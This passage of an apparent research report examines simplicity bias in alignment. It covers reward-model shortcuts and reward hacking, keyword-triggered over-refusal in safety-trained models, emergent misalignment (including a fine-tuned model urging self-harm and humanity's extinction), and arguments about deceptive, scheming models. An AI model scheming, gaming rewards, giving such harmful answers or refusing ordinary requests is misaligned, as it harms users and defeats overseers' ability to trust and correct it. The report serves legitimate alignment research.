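In theory, rounding a network's weights should harm the aligned solution more than the simplified one if the aligned solution has the higher local learning coefficient (LLC). A higher LLC means a narrower basin in the loss landscape, so small changes to all the weights are more likely to damage the solution.

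Some direct evidence comes from pruning. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019, as Lampinen and colleagues note, that pruning selectively harms performance on rare exceptions within a category. Average accuracy would barely reflect this damage, just as it would hide the failures of the simplified staff records assistant.

That finding does not show whether quantisation has the same effect, or whether either method weakens safety behaviour in language models. A general habit of refusing dangerous requests might survive compression that destroys finer distinctions, because the habit is simpler and training reinforces it more often. The effect also depends on what the compression removes. When Lampinen and colleagues deleted the strongest directions of activity instead of the weakest, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. A developer could test a particular model by measuring its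 accuracy on both routine requests and exceptions before and after compression.

### Human-like representations and the learning of values

A representation that blurs distinctions also affects how quickly a system can learn values from feedback. Suppose a learner predicts people's approval of a new action by averaging the scores of familiar ones, weighted by similarity. Its training data includes a score of 10 for stealing a coin from a shopkeeper and 70 for paying for a coffee. The new action is taking money from a till. If the learner's representation gives this action a similarity of 0.9 to the theft and 0.1 to the purchase, the predicted score is 16. If the representation mainly reflects that all three actions involve money in a shop, the similarities might be 0.5 each, and the prediction rises to 40. If two actions have identical representations, feedback cannot teach the learner to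 score them differently.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people scored each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. Another 200 people collectively judged the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions. The researchers also obtained similarity tables from 20 language and embedding models.

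They define representational alignment as the correlation between a model's similarity judgements and people's. It ranged from 0.06 for the least human-like models to 0.40 for GPT-4. Each table was then given to a simple learning program that could not change it. The program learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps. At each step, it chose one of ten available actions and received roughly the human score as its reward. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions for another 1,000 steps, without further learning.

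Programs with more human-like tables made better choices among the new actions. For morality, representational alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average reward and at −0.69 with the number of bad actions (those scoring below 50). The similarities between familiar and new actions mattered most. When Wynn and colleagues measured alignment on those pairs alone, the correlations strengthened to 0.77 and −0.77.

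During the learning phase, the correlation with reward was weaker, at 0.36, and programs with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that these extra actions scored just under 50 and that severely bad actions became rarer. On new actions, nine of the ten qualities correlated positively with reward, from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities.

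To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers built a useless table in which actions counted as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. The program averaged 71 points for morality on new actions and took about 18 bad actions in 1,000 steps with the human table, compared with 52 points and about 438 bad actions with the length table.

The learning method stayed the same and only the table varied, so within this set-up the table caused the differences in the program's success. It is less certain that human-likeness itself made the difference. People may rate two actions as similar partly because both seem wrong, in which case the human table already contains some of the moral information the program is supposed to learn.

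Wynn and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they changed representational alignment directly. In a simulation, they gradually corrupted a table that initially matched the target values perfectly, and performance declined. But they had built the table from the rewards, so corrupting it removed information about the rewards. In the other experiment, they blended each model's table with the human one, and every program improved as the human share grew. This is stronger evidence that human similarity judgements are useful, though it does not separate their moral content from their other content.

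The human scores are themselves a compressed version of what people value. Averaging 20 ratings gives a score of 50 both to an action that every rater considers neutral and to one that half the raters condemn and half admire. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, so the averages also leave out the views of people who live elsewhere or don't speak English.

The effect was much smaller when language models chose the actions. Wynn and colleagues gave nine models the earlier actions and rewards as text and asked them to pick the next action. Representational alignment correlated at only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral actions. Most of these models averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, probably because their developers had already trained them on human preferences, which left little room for a more human-like representation to help.

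## Shortcuts in reward models and safety training

Training language models on human preferences can make them behave better, but it can also teach them shortcuts. A reward model may score answers partly by their length, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse whenever it sees certain words. The central claim of this report is that training can settle on a simplified solution even when the data specify the aligned one. These language models are far larger than the networks in the arithmetic and cheese experiments, but they are a less direct test of that claim because their training data often reward the shortcut or fail to rule it out.

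### Learning scores from comparisons

A reward model reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the answer people chose, so training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

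Comparisons between answers never completely determine a reward model's scores, however many developers collect, because adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a request leaves the probability that one is preferred to another unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Bias Substitution* that in such data a feature with no bearing on quality can look just like one that matters.

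Response length is often a shortcut for reward models. Suppose, with invented numbers, people choose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons, perhaps because longer answers tend to contain more useful detail. A reward model that only counts words can then lower the loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.611. Because people are inconsistent, suppose the best possible model predicts each choice with only 75% certainty, for a loss of 0.562. Counting words would then achieve 63% of the possible improvement. To achieve the rest, the model would have to judge accuracy, relevance and tone.

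The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that when a reward model reduces an answer to one number, information about length survives because length is easier to represent than a nuanced idea of concision. Other cues are just as simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bias towards paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text by counting how often each appears.

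### Biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. For a set of school maths problems, they paired each correct answer with an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). They then had a language model rewrite the correct answers to be wordier, averaging 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one as often after the rewrite as before.

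None of the five did. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

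The reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the unhedged one higher than the hedged one.

To remove length bias, for example, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over wordy answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and deleted the part of the activity along the resulting direction. This method reduced biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer without noticeably harming overall accuracy. It worked poorly for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, and for a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. So some surface cues seem to have a simple internal form, but not all biases do.

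The reversed length bias suggests that reward models easily learn to use length, whether the data favour long answers or short ones. The curated comparisons may have favoured short answers too often, so the bias does not show that the models ignored correct data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how people judged the cases where length and quality conflict.

*BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs of answers from a public set of human votes in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Real preference data therefore contain exceptions to the rule that longer is better. If a reward model trained on many such votes still scores the longer answer higher in these pairs, it may have learned a simplified version of people's preferences. But some of the votes may be careless,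 and a model meant to predict careful judgement should not match those.

### Training a policy against the score

Once a policy trains against a reward model, a small bias can have a large effect. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If β is 0.02 and two answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy makes an answer with 0.1 more reward about 148 times as likely as the other. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

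Lamparth and colleagues used this value of β to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 against one of the five reward models above. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens, a common remedy for length bias. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. In runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

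Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The policy can no longer gain reward by writing more, so it gains it through another cue that the reward model scores highly. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another cue, even if the testers know the true reward. Testers have to measure the newly trained policy's own answers. None of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning reported the evidence needed to show that the correction had succeeded.

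Two other experiments show how sensitive a policy is to small errors in the score. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), policies trained on a score meant to track correctness. Their answers became 35.2% shorter with no correction for length bias and 33.6% longer with the full correction, but neither change made the answers more correct. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares a fixed reward with one that keeps updating as the policy changes. The policy's answers ended up five to seven times further from expert answers in length under the fixed reward than under the updating one. Even so, the fixed reward ranked the policy's answers above the experts' more than 90% of the time.

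These experiments show why it matters when a reward model drops distinctions. Errors that were rare in the comparison data can become common once the policy starts producing answers that the reward model misjudges. The experiments are not cases of training overriding a correct specification, because the reward was flawed and the policy pursued it quite effectively.

### Refusals that depend on wording and formatting

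Safety training can teach a shortcut even when every label is correct. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. They found that the refusals depended heavily on two surface cues.

One cue models relied on was the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking and may include an instruction to reason first. After fine-tuning on example refusals, a model with 7 billion parameters resisted 99% of the harmful requests in one test set. When the researchers removed the template but left the requests unchanged, it resisted 78%. A 4-billion-parameter model already depended on the template before safety training. Removing the template lowered its resistance by an average of 13.8 points before that training and 13.5 points after standard reinforcement learning.

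The other cue was sensitive vocabulary. The researchers took 150 harmful requests and had a language model reuse the sensitive words from each in a harmless request. For example, it used words from a request for insider-trading tips in a question about presenting unpublished market research at a conference. After standard reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted 98.67% of the harmful requests but also refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. It had learned to react to the words and almost ignored what the person wanted.

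Liu and colleagues also tracked the shortcuts during training. Over the first 40 steps, the model came to depend on the template. From step 40 to about step 100, that dependence weakened while refusals of harmless requests kept rising. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues connect this to gradient starvation.

### How a cue can absorb the loss

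Their explanation relies on a stylised model that is much simpler than a neural network. It predicts a target Y from two features, the person's intent C and a surface cue S:

prediction = θ_C × C + θ_S × S

The cue is nearly the same in every training example, but intent varies widely. Updates to θ_S are therefore consistent across examples, while updates to θ_C are noisy, so the model learns the cue first.

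Suppose the cue is always 1 and every training request calls for a refusal, with a target of 1. As the cue's weight θ_S rises from 0 to 1, the error falls to zero and the model stops learning about intent. Mathematical problems have many different answers, so a constant cue cannot predict them all, and the remaining error forces the model to learn the more complex feature.

Liu and colleagues offer this argument as intuition, not as a general theorem. It assumes a linear model with uncorrelated features and depends on the targets being almost uniform. If half the requests were harmless and had a target of 0, the best constant prediction would be 0.5, and the error would stay at 0.5 on every request until the model learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If only the harmful requests contained sensitive words, the model could still use those words to distinguish them. Including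 harmless requests with the same words prevents this, because then only intent separates the two groups.

### Training against the two cues

The proposed training method adds such requests. It hides one token of a harmful request at a time and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes. It selects up to 15 tokens with the largest effects, has GPT-4o write a harmless request that contains them, and pairs this request with a helpful answer.

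During training, the model also processes each harmful request a second time with its attention to the template blocked, and it has to produce the same safe answer. In reinforcement learning, this step applies only to answers that a judge model has rated as safe.

The researchers tested each part separately on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Harmful requests resisted (%) | Average drop without the template (points) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
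|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 99.9 | 6.5 | 74.3 |
| With added harmless requests | 98.4 | 12.9 | 28.7 |
| With the template blocked | 99.3 | 2.6 | 70.0 |
| With both changes | 97.1 | 3.6 | 31.0 |

The harmless test requests come from datasets designed to look dangerous, so a model would refuse ordinary requests much less often than these. Each change mainly reduced the problem it targeted. Adding harmless requests without the other change nearly doubled the dependence on the template, which resembles the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe. With both changes, the refusal rate on the paired harmless requests fell from 94.67% to 32.67%, while resistance to their harmful counterparts barely changed, at 98.00%.

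Including harmless requests seems to matter more than which words they contain. In a fine-tuning experiment, requests built around randomly chosen words reduced false refusals about two-thirds as much as requests built around selected words. But they also lowered resistance to harmful requests by 10 points, compared with about 4 points for the selected words.

Standard training didn't include the paired requests, so its data did little to penalise a rule that refuses whenever sensitive words appear. The false refusals were mostly a result of underspecification, since most of them disappeared once the data contradicted the rule. The remaining third is harder to explain, because the training data by then included the paired requests. Simplicity bias might have preserved part of the keyword rule, but the model may also have had too few examples or too little training. The experiment does not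 show whether more data of the same kind would remove these refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can change a model's behaviour far outside that set. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to requests unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it in many other models and with other data, including bad medical and financial advice.

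Simplicity is one possible explanation. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or to give bad advice in general. Both rules fit the data, but the narrow rule needs an extra condition limiting it to financial questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

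Zhang and colleagues then looked for training runs that fit the narrow data equally well but caused less damage elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. Some schedules lowered the step size smoothly, while others raised it again at intervals, which might push the model into a different basin.

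They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions. With 24 questions, the lower-loss run scored at most about 16 or 17 points higher out of 100, probably because the sample was small. With 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the largest advantage was only 1.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the score used. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the worse it scored on the unrelated questions.

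The runs may all have reached the same basin, or different basins with the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this on one model and one dataset. Changing the schedule alters the path training takes through the weights but adds no information about how the model should behave elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show whether other changes to training could produce the narrow solution.

The damage varied between test questions, and the model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted where it would occur. The researchers recorded this activity as the model read each question. From these recordings alone, a simple statistical model explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores. Fine-tuning also tended to change the model's activity on test questions in much the same direction as on training questions, especially where the two sets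 had similar representations beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs more diverse examples to learn where the new behaviour should stop.

Harmful content may not be the only cause of misalignment. In the same study, training on the highest-voted answers from an online chemistry forum also made models somewhat misaligned, although the lowest-voted answers did more damage. Perhaps any narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, but Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in models trained on the same prompts as the misaligned ones with good answers instead. The two studies used different data and measurements, so they don't settle how much of the misalignment comes from forgetting safety training.

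### Different kinds of misalignment

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE because most studies reduce emergent misalignment to a single rate, often based on eight questions. EMERGE measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with dangerous activities, and leaves out test items from the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, it reports how much of the remaining room for deterioration a model used up:

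shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate of deceptive answers rises from 20% to 60% therefore has a shift of 0.5.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little only because the fine-tuning method, which trains small added matrices, could not be applied to much of its unusual architecture. Part of the shift in Ministral-3-14B may be a loss of ability, since its capability test scores also fell by nearly seven points.

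Among pairs of models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of 0.00 on those questions, but their shift on discrimination was 0.18. If fine-tuning only strengthened a single tendency to behave badly, the models should behave more alike across the different measures. These results therefore count against the simplest version of the simplicity explanation, though each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and language models did the scoring.

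Other explanations include a misaligned persona already present in the model, which fine-tuning strengthens, and the intent implied by the training data. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, and they consider the cause unresolved. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment but found no stable internal change behind it, and the paper suggests that artefacts of the data and the evaluation may partly explain the misalignment.

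Whatever explains emergent misalignment, a dataset of bad financial advice doesn't specify good behaviour on other subjects. The aligned solution also fits such data worse than a harmful one, contrary to the central claim's assumption. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence about which generalisation training produces when the data permit several.

### A direct test in a language model

A test of the central claim would need correct labels, enough exceptions to make the aligned solution the best fit, and proof that the network can represent that solution. The staff records assistant could serve as the task. Researchers would write a policy precise enough to label every request reliably, generate many different requests, and vary the share of exceptions from, say, 0.1% to 10%.

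They would fine-tune one copy of a language model on this mix and train a second copy on many more exceptions, until it followed the full policy. They would then measure both copies' loss on the original mix. If the second copy had the lower loss, the first had settled on a worse solution although a better one was available to the same network.

Both copies would then continue training on new requests from the original mix. If the first copy eventually learned the exceptions, simplicity would only have delayed the aligned solution. If the first copy never learned them but the second kept them, the outcome would depend on the starting point, as in the grokking experiments. If the second copy lost the exceptions, something in training, such as weight decay, would be favouring the simplified solution despite its higher loss on the data.

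Rare cases are hard to learn even when they are simple, so the experiment also needs a control, such as an equally rare exception that depends on a single code word. If the model learned this exception but not the one that depends on consent and danger, complexity would be a more likely cause of the failure than rarity. Estimates of each solution's LLC could then show whether the switch happens near the critical sample size that the free energy formula predicts.

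None of the language-model experiments above meets all these conditions, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one that does. The closest published counterpart may be the cheese experiment of Elliott and colleagues, in which the reward specified the intended goal. But the network controlling their mouse started with random weights. A pretrained language model may already represent consent and danger, in which case it would need to learn much less to follow the full policy.

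## How complex human values are for a model that already knows about people

A pretrained language model has less to learn about values if it can reuse concepts it already represents. If designers only need to make it apply those concepts, and this takes little extra capacity, simplicity pressure is a much smaller obstacle than it was for the networks in the arithmetic and maze experiments.

### Absolute and relative complexity

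The absolute complexity of something is the length of its shortest complete description. Its relative complexity is the length of the shortest description for a reader who already knows certain things. The score of Bach's *Goldberg Variations* fills dozens of pages, but the title is enough to specify it to a pianist who owns a copy.

Let K be description length, V human values and M everything a model already represents. The absolute complexity of values is K(V), and their complexity relative to the model is K(V | M), where the bar means "given". Apart from a small correction,

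K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M)

Values can therefore have a very long full description, yet a model whose M contains most of the material needs only a short addition to it. Yudkowsky's thesis is about the length of the full description, K(V), but fine-tuning starts from M.

A model's size also limits how much it can encode about human values. A language model with 8 billion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up eight gigabytes, and that space also has to hold what it encodes about grammar, geography and programming. But this limits only the complexity of the model's version of human values, which may leave out distinctions that people make.

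### Pointing to a stored concept

A pointer is a short instruction to use a concept that the model has already stored. Suppose a model keeps a million concepts in a numbered list. Twenty bits can identify any one of them, since 2^20 is just over a million. The one-condition rule for staff records then takes 20 bits, for the pointer to "verified account". The full rule refers to at least six concepts: a need at work, consent, what the purpose requires, danger, medical emergency and court order. Six pointers take 120 bits, plus a few more to specify how the conditions combine.

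But the model may have a single concept of how a conscientious records officer handles personal information. A pointer to that concept would also take 20 bits, so the simplified rule would lose its advantage.

This works only if the boundaries of the stored concept match the intended ones. If the employer's policy on court orders differs from common practice, the difference needs its own description. The model will also have similar concepts, such as what the law requires of a records officer, or what would sound responsible to a rater. These take about as much description and give the same answer on most requests, so simplicity does little to favour one over another. The designers then face underspecification again, and need data on which these concepts give different answers.

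### The argument that values stay expensive

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that human values could remain complex even for a model with perfect knowledge of the facts. They measure "description complexity given a good world model", where a world model is a system's stored knowledge of how the world works. Every model that does well in training needs a good world model, whatever its goal, so the world model adds the same complexity to every candidate and doesn't affect how they compare.

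By this measure, predicting text is a simple goal. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in knowing the world, so a model that already knows it needs little more than the instruction "output what comes next". However, Hubinger and colleagues add that the model also needs some account of how facts turn into the text it sees, such as which websites the developers collected and in which years, and that several accounts may fit the training data but lead to different predictions in new situations.

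Even if a model already knows about people, the goal of satisfying their preferences has to include a rule for computing preferences from facts. Suppose an employee once told her manager that colleagues could have her address, later moved house without telling anyone, and would give a different answer if she knew who was asking. A world model can contain all three facts without specifying which of them determines her preference.

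Hubinger and colleagues compare three ways for a model to end up behaving as its overseers want:

- It stores the full rule for human preferences in its weights.
- It stores a pointer to the place where its world model represents human preferences. This is shorter, but may still take many bits.
- It has some unrelated and very simple long-term goal, and works out what the overseers want each time, because behaving well gets it through training. This is deceptive alignment, and it requires no stored description of human preferences at all.

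Hubinger and colleagues see a similar problem in RLHF. A prompt that asks for a helpful assistant supplies the description of helpfulness when the model is used, but after RLHF the weights have to contain it. The right kind of helpfulness could take longer to describe than a simple goal combined with general reasoning, so simplicity pressure could favor the simple goal. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a possibility, and think it less likely if the result of training depends strongly on where training starts, because RLHF starts from a model that already predicts people.

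### How much a simpler goal would save

This argument's strength depends on how many bits a pointer to human preferences takes. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tried to estimate this kind of number for a related question, whether training would produce a schemer. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, so training could give them a very simple one.

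Carlsmith complains that people discussing this subject rarely make clear what they mean by simplicity. They might mean the length of a program that does what the network does, which depends on the choice of programming language. They might mean the number of parameters the network uses to do it, which he prefers because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. Or they may call a hypothesis simple merely because they consider it likely, in which case its simplicity can't be a reason for thinking it likely.

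He first estimates how many parameters a concept uses. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then uses at most a million parameters, so a schemer without the concept of honesty would save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

A schemer has to understand human values, because it needs to know what its overseers reward. The relevant measure of complexity is therefore how many extra parameters a model needs to pursue a concept it already has. Carlsmith's example is *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. It may be a more complex concept than pleasure, but for someone who has learned both, pursuing it doesn't obviously take more parameters.

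Pointers to simple concepts could still be shorter if a model stored those concepts where they were easier to look up. If pleasure were number 15 in a list and *wabi-sabi* number 125,355, the pointers would need about 4 and 17 bits. To limit how large such differences could be, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts, so pointers need average no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity. He considers this a rough guide to the size of the effect and expects a careful version of the argument to be tricky.

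Whether saving 50 parameters matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith distinguishes two possible reasons. Simple goals might leave more parameters free for earning reward, in which case the saving should be measured as a share of total capacity and is negligible. Or training might favour simplicity apart from any effect on reward. The free energy formula describes this second kind of preference, and it does not include total capacity.

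In the staff records example, the misfit was 0.001 nats per request. If each extra weight adds a half to the LLC, the critical sample size depends on the number of extra weights as follows:

| Extra weights the aligned solution needs | Difference in LLC | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a pointer) | 25 | 317,000 requests |
| 80 (the earlier example) | 40 | 527,000 requests |
| 1,000,000 (a concept learned from scratch) | 500,000 | 11.6 billion requests |

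Already having the concept cuts the data required by a factor of more than 30,000. But with 100,000 requests, the 50 weights still give the simplified solution a complexity advantage of 288 nats. This exceeds its misfit of 100 nats, so the simplified solution is still favored. These figures treat the pretrained knowledge as fixed and ignore the formula's smaller terms, which could matter a good deal when the LLC difference is this small.

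Overall, Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the extra reasoning scheming requires outweighs this advantage. He also doubts that training searches very hard for simple goals. If it did, and if maximising hydrogen happened to be the simplest goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximise hydrogen. It seems more likely that concepts which matter during training become easier to pursue, and this would help the intended goal too.

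He writes in a footnote that a preference for simple theories works well for facts, perhaps because the world's patterns tend to be simple. Unless there are objective moral truths, there is no similar reason to think a simpler goal is more likely to be correct. A network might apply the preference to goals anyway, just as a person can like tidy moral theories while believing that none is true.

### Counting possible goals

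The counting argument reaches a pessimistic conclusion without measuring how complex any particular goal is. As Carlsmith sets it out, a model that earns high reward honestly needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting the gold coins in its current task. A schemer could earn the same reward while pursuing paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time. Since more goals are compatible with being a high-scoring schemer than with being an honest high scorer, training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

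Carlsmith gives some weight to this idea but not to its strict form, which assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the models. A city might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food probably won't pick a restaurant at random.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument entirely. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Four-digit addition has 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 conceivable answers, so almost every function that fits a sample of 992 problems gets the rest wrong. In one experiment, a network trained on such a sample still learned to add.

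SGD finds networks that generalize well even though it could reach bad ones. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to fit their training data almost perfectly but fail on new data. These classifiers scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks were usually close to the good ones in weight space. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

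Some replies to Belrose and Pope's essay accept the parody but reject the conclusion. One commenter says the mistake is to count functions instead of settings of the network's weights. Far more settings produce a simple function than a complex one, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found for random networks, so a count of settings predicts that networks will generalise. Another commenter calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free to take any value. A third asks what counting adds once some possibilities are much more probable than others. This doubt seems right, because a weighted count is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses, and those have to come from evidence about how networks learn.

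Belrose and Pope also argue that this evidence counts against scheming. Networks prefer smooth, low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with treachery. But if this preference makes treachery hard to learn, it should also make rare exceptions harder to learn. The staff records example contains such an exception, because a single fact about a colleague's reasons for moving house reverses the right answer.

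Belrose has also said it would be shocking if networks' simplicity bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. That claim is stronger than the experiments on random networks support, though those networks were tiny and had nothing like goals.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, traces the difficulty to an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. Suppose someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and then draws a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone describes the procedure. Similarly,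 the share of possible goals that are friendly to people depends on how one lists the goals.

A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any list of possible goals. The reply was that a tiny share is weak evidence that an outcome is unlikely when a selection process is at work. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

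The list of all conceivable goals matters even less for a model that learned its concepts from human writing. Its designers have less reason to worry about an arbitrary goal, such as maximizing hydrogen, than about a near miss made of human concepts, such as doing whatever raters approve of. There may be only a handful of these near misses for any given task. Which one the model learns depends on how simply the network can represent each one and how often the training data includes cases where they differ.

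### Natural concepts and values with few dimensions

Some researchers expect the right concepts to be simple for a model to learn. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that most physical systems can be summarised briefly, that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, a container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but temperature and pressure summarise nearly everything that matters to someone outside it.

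If human values are a natural abstraction too, a network would learn them by learning to predict text, and designers would only need to point to them. The comparison of everyday concepts by Shani and colleagues partly supports this, since the models matched people's broad categories much better than the gradations within them. That result is more encouraging for the centre of a concept than for its edges, where unusual moral cases tend to lie.

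Another hopeful view is that values look complicated but vary along only a few main dimensions, which would make them much easier to learn. If a value judgement is a weighted sum of known factors, someone who can get exact scores needs one independent judgement per factor to work out the weights. Having ten factors instead of a thousand would therefore cut the number of judgements needed from a thousand to ten.

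The separate measurements by Domingues and colleagues are evidence against the view that a single factor controls all of a model's bad behaviour, although emergent misalignment might seem to support it.

Even if a single number controlled how good a model's behavior was, goodness would not be simple in the absolute sense. Similarly, one direction in a model's activity might control how much its text concerns jazz, but someone who has never heard music would learn nothing about jazz from a number giving the position along that direction. The number is useful only together with everything else the model has stored. A low-dimensional account of values therefore describes how complex they are relative to what the model already knows.

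Even then, a summary with few dimensions can leave out what matters most. Suppose one factor adds or subtracts 1 point from an action's score, each half the time, and an independent factor, such as the danger to the colleague in hiding, subtracts 5 points in one case in 1,000. The common factor accounts for 97.6% of the variation in scores. A researcher who kept only the dimension with the most variation would drop the rare factor and lose just 2.4% of the variation, even though the rare factor counts five times as much as the common one whenever it applies.

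Another argument for simple values is that their inborn starting point must have a fairly short description. The human genome contains roughly 750 megabytes of information, and only a small part of it can be devoted to the brain's systems of reward and motivation. But adult values also depend on upbringing, culture and experience, and a short learning rule applied to a long life can produce values with a long description. A machine would need the experience as well as the rule to reconstruct those values. Human writing records much of that experience, though unevenly.

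### Recovering the intended rule from flawed feedback

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that if a model already has the right concept, simplicity pressure might help it learn the intended behaviour despite mistakes in its training data. When feedback is close to what people really want, the intended behaviour may be the simplest one that nearly fits the data, and a model with suitable prior knowledge would learn it and ignore the errors.

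As support, they cite a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes. They found the correct answers more reliably after some training on unlabelled data related to the task, which may have made the relevant concepts easier to use.

The conjecture is more plausible for some errors than for others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, listing them takes about 280 bits and no rule can shorten the list, so learning them gains nothing in simplicity. But if the raters made all 50 mistakes because an answer flattered them, a 20-bit pointer to flattery can replace the list, and the simplest account of the labels then includes the mistakes. Harris and colleagues likewise expect models to learn systematic errors such as sycophancy, because a simple but undesirable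 rule explains so much of the feedback.

Their method, evaluation-conditioned training, is meant to address these systematic errors. During training, each request comes with a description of whoever will judge the answer, including their biases. When people use the model after training, the request describes an ideal judge instead. In effect, the designers write the pointer into the prompt, so the model does not have to learn it during training.

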